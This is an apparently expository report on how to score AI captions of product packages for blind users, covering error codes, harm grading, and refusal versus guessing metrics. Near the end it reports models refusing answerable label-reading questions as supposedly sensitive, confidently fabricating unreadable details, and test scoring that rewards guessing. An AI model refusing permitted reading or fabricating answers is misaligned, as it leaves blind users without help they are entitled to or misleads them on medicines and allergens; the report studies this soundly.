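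Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used a finer codebook for follow-up questions in their diary study. They first decided whether the photograph contained enough evidence to answer the question. If it did, they gave the answer one of seven codes. The table applies the codes to an invented question about a frozen curry, "How long do I microwave this, and at what power?" The correct answer, printed on the box, is four minutes at 800 watts.

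| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answers the whole question without error | "Four minutes at 800 watts" |
| Partially correct | Incomplete, but nothing false | "Four minutes" |
| Partially incorrect | Some of it true, some false | "Four minutes at 600 watts" |
| Incorrect | Only false information | "Six minutes at 600 watts" |
| Abstained | The model states that it cannot provide the information | "I can't read the instructions" |
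| No response | A technical failure | An error message |
| Ignored | Only unrelated information | "A curry in a cardboard sleeve" |

The distinction between "partially correct" and "partially incorrect" is the most useful part of this codebook. A user who hears only "four minutes" knows that she still needs the power setting, but "four minutes at 600 watts" sounds complete even if the wattage is wrong.

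The distinction between "partially incorrect" and "incorrect" is less useful, because it depends on how much true information surrounds the error. If someone asks for the strength of 100 mg ibuprofen tablets, the reply "200 mg" is incorrect, while "These are ibuprofen tablets, 200 mg" could count as partially incorrect, although both would mislead the user about the dose. The codes also don't record omissions in answers that contain something false, since "partially correct" is only for answers with no false information.

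For opening captions, the same researchers used a simpler scale. A caption scored 3 if it contained no invented or false information, 2 if it contained one such error, and 1 if it contained more than one. The scale did not penalize vagueness, so "a can of food" would score 3 for any can of food.

### One caption marked three ways

GPT-4.1's caption for another photograph of the Mucinex box described "Mucinex expectorant tablets" that relieve chest congestion, for adults and children over 12. The reference record also required "maximum strength", which the caption left out. Applying the seven codes means treating the caption as an answer to "What is this?" The coding in the table is based on the assumption that the missing words are at least partly legible and the other claims are on the box.

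| Method | Result | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per caption | Incorrect | The product and brand were right, and nothing was false |
| Seven codes | Partially correct | Which fact was missing |
| Field by field | Product right, brand right, variety omitted | Whether the caption as a whole was good enough |

Field-by-field marking gives the most detail about this caption, but its totals don't show how many captions are completely right. Suppose two models each caption 100 products with three required fields, and each makes 30 errors, so both get 90% of the fields right. The first model's errors fall on 30 different products, so 70 of its captions are completely right. The second gets all three fields wrong on ten products, so 90 are completely right.

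The all-fields score captures this difference, but it also depends on the number of fields. If a model gets each of three fields right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, its all-fields score is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%. With seven required fields, it would be 69.8%. A lower score may mean only that the evaluator asked for more facts, so all-fields scores from tests with different records are not comparable.

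Errors on real packages are unlikely to be independent. A model that mistakes a box of cereal for macaroni will probably get the brand and variety wrong too, so its all-fields score may be well above 85.7%.

Without knowing how the errors overlap, readers also can't calculate a model's average accuracy per field from its published pass rate. GPT-4.1 passed on 74.9% of Garg's low-quality photographs. If every record had three fields, its average accuracy per field could range from 74.9% (if every failed caption got all three wrong) to 91.6% (if each got only one wrong).

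### The case for and against strict marking

The best argument for an all-fields score is that the correct parts of a caption can make the wrong part more believable. Garg and colleagues point out that blind users may find partly correct captions harder to assess. If the product is a can of Hillside pears, partial credit would give "a can of Hillside peaches" two marks out of three, even though the fruit, the most useful fact, is wrong.

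Somil and colleagues give no credit for a nearly correct answer in their safety-related scores for medicines, but they record the size of the error separately to help diagnose the model. For ordinary text, they deduct only a little credit for a small misspelling.

A single strict verdict treats a missing flavour like a wrong medicine. It can also reward guessing. If a blurred flavour is still partly legible, "Hillside soup, but I can't read the flavour" fails, while a guess might pass. Garg and colleagues recommend developing models that withhold only the uncertain parts of a caption, but their own marking would fail such a caption whenever the withheld part was in the reference record.

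An evaluator who marks each field separately can derive the results of the other methods from those marks. A caption passes the all-fields test if every required, legible field is right and the annotator found no wrong value or invented detail anywhere else. The field marks also give the main codes from the diary study, where omissions alone make an answer partially correct and a mixture of true and false fields makes it partially incorrect. An evaluator who records only a single verdict would have to mark the captions again to get the field marks, so the field marks should be collected first. The all-fields score then shows how often a user could rely on the whole caption, and the counts of each kind of error show what went wrong in the rest.

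### Borderline cases

Calling Coke Zero "Diet Coke", or the reverse, is a wrong value. Both are sugar-free and have the same brand, but they are different drinks, and someone who wants one may dislike the other. The mistake is usually harmless, which should affect its severity grade but not its kind. "Coke Zero Sugar" is an accepted name for Coke Zero because Coca-Cola renamed the drink in 2017. Plain "Coke" is also a wrong value, rather than an answer that is too general, because most listeners would take it to mean the ordinary drink with sugar.

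The same reasoning applies whenever a shortened name belongs to another product. Llama captioned a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends as "Lemon Head" and gave the variety as lemon. Lemonhead is a separate sweet, so the caption named the wrong product. Garg's list instead records the sub-brand and the word "chewy" as missing.

**Misspelled names.** Two models read the cut-off "M" of Mucinex as an "A" and called the medicine "Aucinex". Garg's team marked the brand wrong in both captions, even though they allowed minor spelling mistakes. That was the right decision for a medicine, because drugs with similar names can have very different effects. For example, hydroxyzine is an antihistamine, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. Medicine names should match exactly. For food, a misspelling can pass if a listener would still recognise the name and no other product has it.

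**Wrong package colour.** GPT-4.1's caption described a packet of Tide Pods as orange, yellow and purple, while Gemini's described a red background with orange, yellow and blue stripes. Both captions passed because the reference record did not include colour. Leaving colour out is reasonable in a test of product identification, especially as people may disagree about colours in a dark or blurred photograph. The evaluator should still count clear colour errors separately, since someone with low vision may use colour to find the packet again. If the colour identifies the variety, as with lipstick or hair dye, it is a required field and an error counts as a wrong value.

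Two models correctly completed the name on the Tide packet from a photograph that showed only "Tid" and "DS". This answer is right if the legibility label for the name is "partly". If the label is "not at all", the name counts as an invented detail and the answer fails the all-fields test, even though the user has heard the right name. Some readers will find that too harsh, so the evaluator should publish the number of such guesses and the score if they were counted as passes.

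## Grading errors by the harm they could cause

Suppose two models are each tested on 100 products. One gives the wrong scent for ten laundry detergents. The other gives the wrong scent for nine detergents and the wrong type for one insulin product. Both models have ten wrong values and an all-fields score of 90%, but only the insulin error could put somebody in hospital.

Averages can hide dangerous errors even when a test includes them. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) studied an app that recognises outdoor objects for people with low vision. The app's high accuracy on objects such as cars masked poor results on pavements and crossings, which matter more for safety. The paper recommends measures that match the consequences of errors. *Position* (2026) argues that AI assistants for blind people should minimise the worst-case risk, such as a misread medicine label, instead of only improving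 average helpfulness.

### Three questions about each error

To grade an error, the evaluator asks three questions:

1. What would the user do on hearing this answer?
2. What harm could follow?
3. Would she notice the mistake in time to prevent it?

The severity grade is the worst harm that could reasonably happen before the user notices the error. If the model captions a can of pears as "peaches", she finds out when she opens it, and the worst result is usually a ruined dessert. If it names the wrong insulin, she may not find out until she feels ill. The grade leaves out how often the error occurs, because the test measures that separately.

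Some tests of vision-language models already report "severity", but their scales don't measure potential harm. The rubric in *Beyond Seeing* (2026) grades errors as minor, moderate or major by how much they change the understanding of a scene. A missed decimal point on a medicine box could therefore count as minor, even though it multiplies the dose by ten. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 for how firmly an answer states something the picture doesn't support. On that scale, a confident mistake about a detergent's scent could be rated more severe than a hesitant mistake about a dose.

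### How often blind users notice a wrong answer

The third question is the hardest for a sighted evaluator to answer by guesswork. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) tested it with 12 blind and low-vision people in their own homes. Each participant received 15 products, some easy to confuse by touch, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. An experimenter on a video call first told them what the products were. They picked up a product at random, photographed it with an iPhone app called URCam and heard a label. If the app returned "Don't know", they took more pictures until it gave a label. They then said whether they thought the label was right and how certain they were. After all 15 products, they repeated the task in a different order, for 30 trials each.

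The app was right in 76% of trials, and participants noticed an average of 49% of its mistakes. When they accepted a wrong label, they were "certain" or "very certain" 84% of the time. They caught 51% of the mistakes in the first round and 46% when they repeated the task, but the difference was not significant. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

Participants caught errors more easily when the product felt different from what the app named. One said it was easy to tell when the app confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because broth is more liquid. Another noticed a mistake only because the app gave the same flavour, apricot, for two similar cans of sparkling water, a clue that someone with a single can would not have had.

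The 49% comes from a test of URCam, an image classifier that chose from a short list of labels. It is not an estimate for today's apps, because a vision-language model writes a whole caption. The extra details may give the user more to check, but Hong and Kacorri suggest that longer descriptions could also make errors harder to detect. The participants also knew which 15 products they had and were looking for mistakes, which probably helped them. In daily life, many people don't check at all. The 12 participants described 20 cases of one person regularly using one app, and in nine of them that person never verified the app's answers.

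For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they check what AI tells them. One could distinguish beans, corn and tomatoes by shaking the can. Another was told that a packet might be an ice pop but could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. A third used Be My AI in a familiar bar and knew it had made up some of the brands because the bar didn't sell them. Context also helps with misread words. One participant had never heard of "Heetos" and assumed the packet said Cheetos.

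These checks fail when the wrong answer is as plausible as the right one. Seeing AI gave one participant a due date of 1 October for some paperwork, instead of 10 January, because it misinterpreted "10/01". It could misinterpret an expiry date in the same way, and the user would notice nothing odd.

Checking with a second app doesn't always resolve uncertainty. One participant photographed a room with two apps and couldn't tell whether it contained a clock or a hat. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) also reports that blind users cross-check answers. Agreement between apps is weaker evidence than it seems, since both may use the same underlying model.

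Many of Alharbi's participants limited the risk by using AI where they already had a good idea of the answer, and some turned to sighted people when accuracy mattered. An evaluator shouldn't count on every user, especially a beginner, to be this careful. It is safest to assume that the user won't notice a mistake unless the evaluator can name something that would alert the user in time.

### Harm from labels that people could not read

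Before these apps existed, blind people were taking the wrong medicines because they couldn't read the labels. AFB's *Access to Drug Labels Survey Report*, from December 2008, is based on about 100 people's answers to four open questions online. One man could not tell his insulin bottles apart, gave himself the wrong one and ended up in hospital. A woman with multiple sclerosis kept using prefilled syringes after they had expired because she couldn't check the date. She relapsed, spent three weeks in hospital and two in rehabilitation, and couldn't return to work for another three months.

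Some respondents identified medicines by smell, size, texture or shape, and many worried about relying on such clues. Two kinds of tablet can feel the same, and people can't tell a tablet's strength by touch or smell.

The survey can't show how common this harm is. The respondents were volunteers, and one of the four questions asked about negative consequences, so people with a bad experience were probably more likely to take part. AFB ran the survey as part of a campaign for accessible labels. Some of the harm began when pharmacies supplied the wrong item, and none of the accounts involves an AI model. The accounts are still good evidence that confusing two insulins or missing an expiry date can put somebody in hospital.

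### Whether inventing a fact is worse than leaving one out

The expired syringes harmed someone because she was missing a fact. Jayaraman, whose phone program reads prescriptions, nevertheless ranks omissions below false statements. The full order, from worst to least bad, is:

1. The program names a medicine that is not on the prescription.
2. It names the right medicine but gets the frequency or duration wrong.
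3. It leaves out a medicine.
4. It proposes nothing and doesn't explain why.

Jayaraman calls this order a design choice, not a clinical finding. The program shows each medicine on a card that the user can turn into a reminder, so a false card could lead to a reminder for the wrong drug. If a card is missing, the user still has the paper prescription. This reasoning holds only if the user can read the paper. A blind person who hears only two of her three medicines read out may have no way to know there is a third.

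Allergens are a good test of the order. Suppose someone with a peanut allergy asks a model to describe a granola bar.

| Error | What the package says | What she may do |
|---|---|---|
| "It has no peanuts" (wrong value) | Contains peanuts | Eat it without further checks |
| "A chewy granola bar" (omission) | Contains peanuts | Eat it, or ask about peanuts first |
| "It contains peanuts" (invented detail) | Nothing about peanuts | Leave it and eat something else |

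Here the invented detail does the least harm, and the omission does much more. The false reassurance is the worst because it also removes her reason to ask. Two false statements about the same allergen can therefore be at opposite ends of the scale, depending on whether they lead her towards the danger or away from it.

False alarms can also cause harm. If a model wrongly reports that an adrenaline injector has expired, its owner may throw it away and have nothing to use in an emergency.

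*When AI Gets it Wrong* (2026) ranks errors in almost the reverse of Jayaraman's order. It concludes from a simulated evaluation of systems that support medication decisions that missed drug interactions and other missed risks are the most dangerous failures. The simulation did not involve blind users, so it can't establish which errors are most dangerous in product captions, but it is another reason not to grade errors by their type.

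It is better to record the source of the harm separately from its severity. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) does this for advice on eye disease. Its rubric covers whether the harm comes from something the model recommended, something it left out, or both, and whether the worst harm that could follow is mild, moderate or severe.

### What medication safety offers

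Hospitals and pharmacies already have a scale for medication errors, a nine-category index published by NCC MERP (2022), a US council for preventing such errors. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, and C covers errors that reached the patient without causing harm. E covers errors that may have caused temporary harm and required intervention, F covers those that may have put the patient in hospital, and I covers those that may have contributed to a death. Under the index, an error of omission counts as reaching the patient.

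The index classifies errors by what happened to the patient, but a test on photographs involves no patients. The same misread dose could fall in category C or F, depending on luck. An evaluator needs to grade potential harm instead. For *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated the harm that each wrong recommendation could cause, using five World Health Organization classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death.

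Nine categories may also be more than people can apply consistently. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 people classified 27 invented cases with the NCC MERP index. The agreement coefficient was 0.61 with nine categories and 0.74 after the researchers merged them into six. This only modestly supports a shorter scale, because the margins of error overlap and merging categories automatically removes some disagreements.

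Lists of easily confused medicines help evaluators find errors that sound harmless but could hurt someone. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) lists drug names that look or sound alike, such as hydroxyzine and hydralazine. It also lists different drugs sold under one brand name, such as Kaopectate, which appears both as bismuth subsalicylate, which treats diarrhoea, and as docusate calcium, which softens stools. If a caption gives only the brand, someone with diarrhoea could take the stool softener and make it worse.

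An evaluator can use the list to choose similar pairs for the test and to pick out errors that a pharmacist should grade. The list doesn't rate the harm from each confusion. One remedy it suggests is to put capital letters in the middle of a name (as in "hydrOXYzine"), but this doesn't help someone who only hears the name.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method from the aerospace and car industries for answering questions similar to the three above. A team lists everything that could go wrong and rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. It then multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" of up to 1,000.

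Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that this multiplication is mathematically invalid because the ratings are ordinal. They rank failures without measuring the distance between them, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. In one of their examples, two failures have a risk number of 192, the first from 3 × 8 × 8 and the second from 8 × 3 × 8, with severity listed first. Adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216.

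Multiplication can also rank trivial errors above dangerous ones. Suppose a team rates a mix-up between insulins 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 5 for difficulty of detection, which gives 100. It rates a mistaken lipstick shade 2, 8 and 7, which gives 112, so the lipstick error gets higher priority. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, published in July 2025, still multiplies the same three ratings.

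Shebl and colleagues also found that two hospital teams, each analysing how their hospital used two antibiotics, had left doses that staff forgot to give off their lists of possible failures. Yet omitted doses accounted for seven of the 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' records, more than any other failure. Evaluators could easily overlook omissions in the same way when they list dangerous captions from memory. They can avoid this by going through the reference record and asking, for each field, what could happen if the answer left it out.

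### A four-level scale

Four levels are enough to separate errors that call for different responses. They have names instead of numbers to discourage people from multiplying or averaging them.

| Grade | Worst harm that could reasonably happen before the user notices |
|---|---|
| Negligible | None: she would do much the same thing with the right answer |
| Nuisance | Wasted time, money or food, damaged belongings, or embarrassment |
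| Harmful | Illness or injury that passes without a hospital stay |
| Dangerous | A hospital stay, lasting injury or death |

The line between "harmful" and "dangerous" roughly matches the one between categories E and F in the NCC MERP index. The next table applies the scale to six invented errors. In each case, the photograph shows the fact that the answer omits or gets wrong.

| Error | What the user might do | What could happen before she notices | Grade |
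|---|---|---|---|
| Canned pears called "peaches" | Open the can to make a peach dessert | She wastes a can of pears | Nuisance |
| Peanuts left out of the description of a granola bar | Eat it, although she has a peanut allergy | A severe allergic reaction | Dangerous |
| Rapid-acting insulin called "long-acting" | Inject her usual dose of long-acting insulin | Her blood sugar falls dangerously low | Dangerous |
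| Docusate calcium called only "Kaopectate" | Take it for diarrhoea | The diarrhoea gets worse | Harmful |
| "Do not mix with bleach" left out for a limescale remover | Use it together with bleach | She breathes in chlorine gas | Dangerous |
| Lavender laundry detergent called "lemon" | Wash her clothes as usual | Her clothes smell of lavender | Negligible |

Two of the three dangerous errors are omissions. The third question includes the words "in time" because of cases like the limescale remover, where she would probably smell the gas, but only after she had started breathing it.

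The AFB survey's accounts of hospital stays support the grade for insulin. The grades for food and cleaners are judgements without comparable evidence, so an allergy specialist and a poison centre should review them before anyone uses them in a real test.

### Who should set the grades, and for whom

Blind users are the best judges of what they would do with an answer and whether they would notice a mistake. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants said that Seeing AI sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but not "wrong enough to call it wrong", which a sighted annotator could not have known. But clinicians should judge the possible harm, because the same participant may not know what a reduced-sodium soup could do to someone with heart failure.

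Clinicians don't always agree on how severe an error is. In *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system*, the agreement coefficient for pharmacists' grades was 0.42 for severity, compared with 0.86 for whether the problem had been resolved. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three experts used the NCC MERP index to classify 118 errors in prescriptions for children's intravenous feeding, and all three agreed on only 23.

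Settling the grades before marking begins is better than having each annotator estimate harm from scratch. For every combination of product and field, several blind people can describe privately what they would do after a wrong answer and what would make them suspicious. At least two clinicians then grade the harm, and the group discusses any differences. This produces rules such as "wrong type of insulin: dangerous". Annotators apply the rules and send anything unexpected back to the group.

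Everyone can use the same four levels, but the grade for a given error will vary from person to person. Calling peaches "pears" is a nuisance in most homes, but it could be dangerous for the survey respondent's husband who is very allergic to peaches. Even getting a detergent's scent wrong could harm someone whose skin reacts to lavender.

The evaluator can grade each error for several user profiles. One profile has no allergies or medical restrictions, and each of the others has a particular need, such as avoiding peanuts or salt. If a model leaves peanuts out of six food captions, none of those errors would count as dangerous for the first profile, but all six would for the peanut profile. These figures should stay separate, because weighting them by the small share of people who have a peanut allergy would make the six errors almost disappear from the total.

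Grading every error by the harm it could do to the most vulnerable person imaginable would put nearly every mistake about food in the most severe grade, because almost any ingredient is dangerous to somebody. A practical limit is to create user profiles only for the allergens that the law requires on labels and for other needs that the blind participants raise.

A search in December 2026 found no harm scale validated with blind users, but it could have missed one because it included only three queries to a preprint archive and one to the wider web. The test by Somil and colleagues has severity tiers for prescriptions. The closest match for blind users came from Zhao and colleagues, who prompted an automatic judge to identify up to two failures in an answer to a blind person and put the most critical first. Their prompt doesn't define any levels of harm.

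The four-level scale is also unvalidated. An evaluator could test it by giving blind participants real products, playing them a mixture of right and wrong captions, and asking what they would do next. The products would have to be safe to handle, so medicine and cleaner packages would need harmless contents. If participants regularly miss errors that the group expected them to catch, the grades for those errors are too low.

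## Scoring refusals, hedged answers and follow-up questions

A model that answered "I can't tell" to every photograph would make no dangerous errors, but it would be useless. But scoring can also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, a guess can only raise the score. Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined marked answers simply as right or wrong, so developers who tune a model to do well on such tests are training it to guess.

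A test of product identification should penalize wrong answers more than refusals, but it should also penalize a model for refusing to read legible print.

### When "I can't tell" is the right answer

Whether a refusal is right depends on the legibility label for the fact the user needs, such as the strength of the tablets in a box.

| Legibility of the strength | If the model gives a strength | If the model says it can't tell |
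|---|---|---|
| Clearly | Right, or a wrong value | It withholds a readable fact |
| Partly | Right, or a wrong value | It withholds a fact that a careful person could work out |
| Not at all | An invented detail | This is the right answer |

Somil and colleagues count a blank in the middle row as a miss, but this is open to dispute. For a blind person about to take a tablet, a refusal may only mean she has to take another photograph, while a misreading could make her ill. The evaluator should count refusals on partly legible print separately from refusals on clear print.

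VizWiz's "unanswerable" labels cannot replace this check. Gurari and colleagues told crowdworkers to choose that label if they could not answer the question from the picture, but to give an answer most people would agree on if they had to speculate. Two careful workers could follow those instructions and disagree. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), Huh, Xu and colleagues gave 600 VizWiz questions to 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people. Crowdworkers had judged 230 of the questions unanswerable, but 62% of the experts' replies to those questions contained an answer.

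The same study shows why a test needs answerable questions as well. The experts admitted difficulty in 56% of their replies to the unanswerable questions, and GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, did so in 59%. On those questions alone, the model looks as careful as the experts. But it also admitted difficulty in 38% of its replies to answerable questions, compared with the experts' 6%. (A GPT-4 classifier sorted most of the sentences, so these percentages are approximate.)

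A good refusal also correctly explains why the model can't answer. According to *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), users who get no specific feedback tend to blame themselves for the failure. If the edge of the box is outside the frame but the model reports a blurry picture, the user will hold the phone steadier and keep pointing it at the same wrong place. The annotator should compare the model's reason with the reason recorded on the photograph sheet.

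*VB* (2026), a test of what models can tell from a picture, also scores the reason. It uses small edits to check that a model changes its judgement only when the evidence changes. An evaluator can do something similar by cropping a medicine's strength out of a photograph. The model should give the strength for the original and decline to give it for the cropped copy.

### Coverage, error rate and the cost of a wrong answer

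*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) reports coverage, the share of questions the model answers, alongside "risk", the share of those answers that are wrong. "Error rate among answered questions" is a clearer name here, because the measure doesn't account for the harm an error could cause.

Suppose two models each receive the same 100 questions, all of them answerable.

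| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 76 |
| Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Refused | 0 | 20 |
| Coverage | 100% | 80% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 10% | 5% |

Model B has half the error rate, giving six fewer wrong answers but 20 more refusals. It is therefore better only if a wrong answer is more than 20/6, or about 3.3, times as bad for the user as a refusal.

This break-even figure lets an evaluator use the severity grades without turning them into numbers. Misidentifying a type of insulin is clearly worse than making 3.3 calls to a volunteer, so B would be the better choice for reading insulin labels if it performed this way on them. Many people would prefer A for identifying a detergent's scent. The evaluator should calculate the figure for each group of products, because a model that rarely guesses about soup may often guess about tablets. *More Than Just Access* (2026),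 a study of blind and low-vision users, recommends a more cautious mode for high-stakes tasks such as medical ones.

Whitehead's team also combine the results in one score, called Effective Reliability. In its simplest form, a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Over the 100 questions, model A gets 90 − 10*c* and model B gets 76 − 4*c*. If *c* is 1, A wins 80 to 72. If *c* is 10, B wins 36 to −10. The two are level when *c* is about 2.3. This is the same break-even point as before, because a refusal then scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores about 3.3 points less. Anyone who publishes such a score has to publish *c* as well, since it can decide which model wins.

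Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model the penalty in advance. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 9 points at a 90% threshold and about 2.3 at 70%. This is fair to the models, but a blind person asking about a tin doesn't state a penalty. To learn how an app behaves, an evaluator should keep the app's own instructions and run the version with a stated penalty as an extra test.

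Lowering the error rate by refusing can be expensive. Whitehead's team found that models with over 70% accuracy could keep their error rate down to 1% only by answering fewer than 7.5% of the questions, at least when they relied on the models' own probabilities. Those models are now old. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gives newer figures, from 300 questions about videos:

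| Coverage | Error rate among answered questions |
|---|---|
| 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 17.3% | 1.9% |

The 1.9% error rate comes from one error in 52 answers, so the true rate could be much higher. Making such a table requires a confidence score for every answer, so an evaluator who has only an app's text can report just one row.

### RxScribe Bench and the fields that models skip

RxScribe Bench, the prescription test by Somil and colleagues, shows how much the scoring of skipped fields can matter. Four models each read 200 handwritten prescriptions three times, for 600 readings per model. Blind people did not take the pictures, and the models filled in a form instead of talking to a user, so the scores can't predict how well an app will read a pharmacy label at home. The scoring method would still work for that task.

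The test has four separate measures, which the researchers call axes, and deliberately no overall score:

- **Correctness** combines the share of the model's values that are right with the share of the sheet's values that it found.
- **Hallucination** counts made-up entries in three tiers of severity.
- **Engagement** is how often the model attempts hard fields (partial or blurred), clear fields and absent ones.
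- **Robustness** compares its scores on hard and clear handwriting.

Tier 1 covers invented medicines and wrong active ingredients, which can directly harm a patient. Tier 2 covers invented clinical facts, such as a lab test nobody ordered, and tier 3 covers administrative details.

| | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark 1.2 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 68.1% | 67.0% | 64.5% | 61.7% |
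| Tier 1 fabrications | 600 | 530 | 446 | 549 |
| Tier 2 fabrications | 790 | 833 | 595 | 892 |
| Tier 3 fabrications | 381 | 474 | 325 | 770 |
| Hard fields attempted | 77.8% | 80.6% | 75.8% | 80.1% |
| Clear fields attempted | 88.7% | 88.2% | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| Absent fields left blank | 92.6% | 82.9% | 91.3% | 79.4% |

GPT-5.6 had the highest correctness but also made the most tier 1 fabrications, the most dangerous kind of error, averaging one per prescription reading. A comparison based on correctness alone would have missed this. Gemini and Claude attempted more of the hard fields than the other models, but they also filled in more fields that were absent from the sheet.

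The models left many legible fields blank. GPT-5.6 left 386 hard fields and 2,227 clear ones blank. It left hard fields blank at about twice the rate of clear ones, but clear fields were so much more common that they made up 85% of the blanks.

The models scored differently on medicines than on the rest of the sheet. Somil's team think their stricter marking of medicines explains at least as much of this gap as any difference in how well the models read.

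The ranking on hard fields depends on what happens to the ones a model skips.

| Model | Score on the hard fields it attempted | Share attempted | Score with skipped fields as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 63.4% (first) | 75.8% | 48.1% (third) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.3% (second) | 80.6% | 51.0% (first) |
| GPT-5.6 | 63.3% (third) | 77.8% | 49.2% (second) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.9% (fourth) | 80.1% | 46.4% (fourth) |

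The last column is the product of the two before it. Muse Spark has a tiny lead in the first column and attempted fewer hard fields than any other model. If it skipped the ones it was most likely to get wrong, as the researchers believe, its score comes from an easier set of fields.

Counting skipped fields as zero corrects for this but brings back the reward for guessing, because a blank and a wrong dose now get the same mark. For every 100 hard fields, Gemini lost 29.6 marks through wrong or imperfect readings and skipped 19.4 fields. Muse Spark lost 27.7 marks and skipped 24.2 fields. By the same arithmetic as for models A and B, Muse Spark returns to first place if a wrong reading is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a blank. That figure is rough, because the differences are small and some of the lost marks were for near misses. For a medicine label, most people would probably consider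 a wrong reading well over 2.6 times as bad as a blank.

### When the photograph doesn't contain the answer

Declining is harder when the fact exists but the photograph doesn't show it. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built MM-AQA to test this, with 2,079 questions based on science problems and long documents. They made about half of the questions unanswerable, for example by masking, cropping or blurring the picture, or by rewriting the question. They ran the test with ordinary instructions that left models free to decline, and again with a strong warning about the consequences of wrong answers. The table gives results for the science problems.

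| Model | Unanswerable questions declined: ordinary instructions | With the warning | Answerable questions right: ordinary instructions | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 60.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% | 18.2% | 50.0% | 47.3% |

A model's refusal rate depends heavily on its instructions, so an evaluator who reports the rate should publish the instructions too. The warning helped a great deal and reduced accuracy only modestly, but all three models still answered most of the unanswerable questions. When additional copies of the model checked each answer, the model refused more often but was no better at choosing which questions to refuse. With this checking and ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 82.9% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 38.2%.

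In a further analysis, with the warning in place, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of questions that made no sense but only 26.2% of those where masking or cropping had removed part of the picture. Of these problems, cropping is the most like a can that is half outside the frame. The percentages won't carry over, because these are 2025 models and the pictures are not blind people's photographs, but an evaluator should include plenty of products that are only partly in view.

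Karamolegkou and colleagues wrote 882 questions about 98 videos from ORBIT, a collection of recordings made by blind people. A third of the questions were about something the video did not show. In one case, the model was asked what was written on a parcel and answered "Amazon". Seven models scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on these unanswerable questions. The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" where appropriate. Most still scored 50% or less, while two improved sharply but began refusing questions that could be answered from the videos.

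All seven were small, freely available models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's apps perform, but the case for including such questions doesn't depend on those scores. Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt (2026, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*) that being able to refrain from answering is at least as important in an assistive tool as being able to answer.

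Reporting both recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines) and precision (the share of its refusals that are justified) shows whether a model refuses too rarely or too often. If 20 out of 100 questions are unanswerable and a model refuses all 100, its recall is 100% but its precision is 20%. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports both for questions about where things are in a picture, some of which were unanswerable because an object was hidden. No model scored above 55% on both.

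### What happens after the caption

In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants asked at least one follow-up question in 375 of the 551 entries (68%). For each follow-up, the app sent GPT-4o the photograph again, along with the conversation so far. The 20 participants, aged 19 to 75, already used apps such as Seeing AI, and each contributed 5 to 62 entries. They used AI for real purposes at home, at work and while travelling, though the researchers had asked them not to base critical decisions on it.

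Answers to follow-up questions contained false information far more often than the opening captions did. The table compares those false answers with refusals for the 549 questions that were answerable from the photograph. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | All answerable questions (549) | Reading text or graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| True, though sometimes incomplete | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
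| Wholly or partly false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| Model declined | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Question ignored, or technical failure | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |
| Coverage | 85.2% | 75.6% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 26.1% | 45.8% |

When the app answered a question about text, nearly half of its answers contained something false. Mistakes such as a wrong medicine dose are easy to believe and hard to check by touch.

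A test of captions alone would have missed all of this. A model can leave hard-to-read print out of a one-sentence caption, but users then ask about the missing details, and they often need those details to tell whether they can eat or take the product.

The model also refused at the wrong times. All 549 questions were answerable, so each of the 59 refusals withheld something the photograph showed. Most refusals to read text happened because the model treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, the model gave a confident answer instead of refusing.

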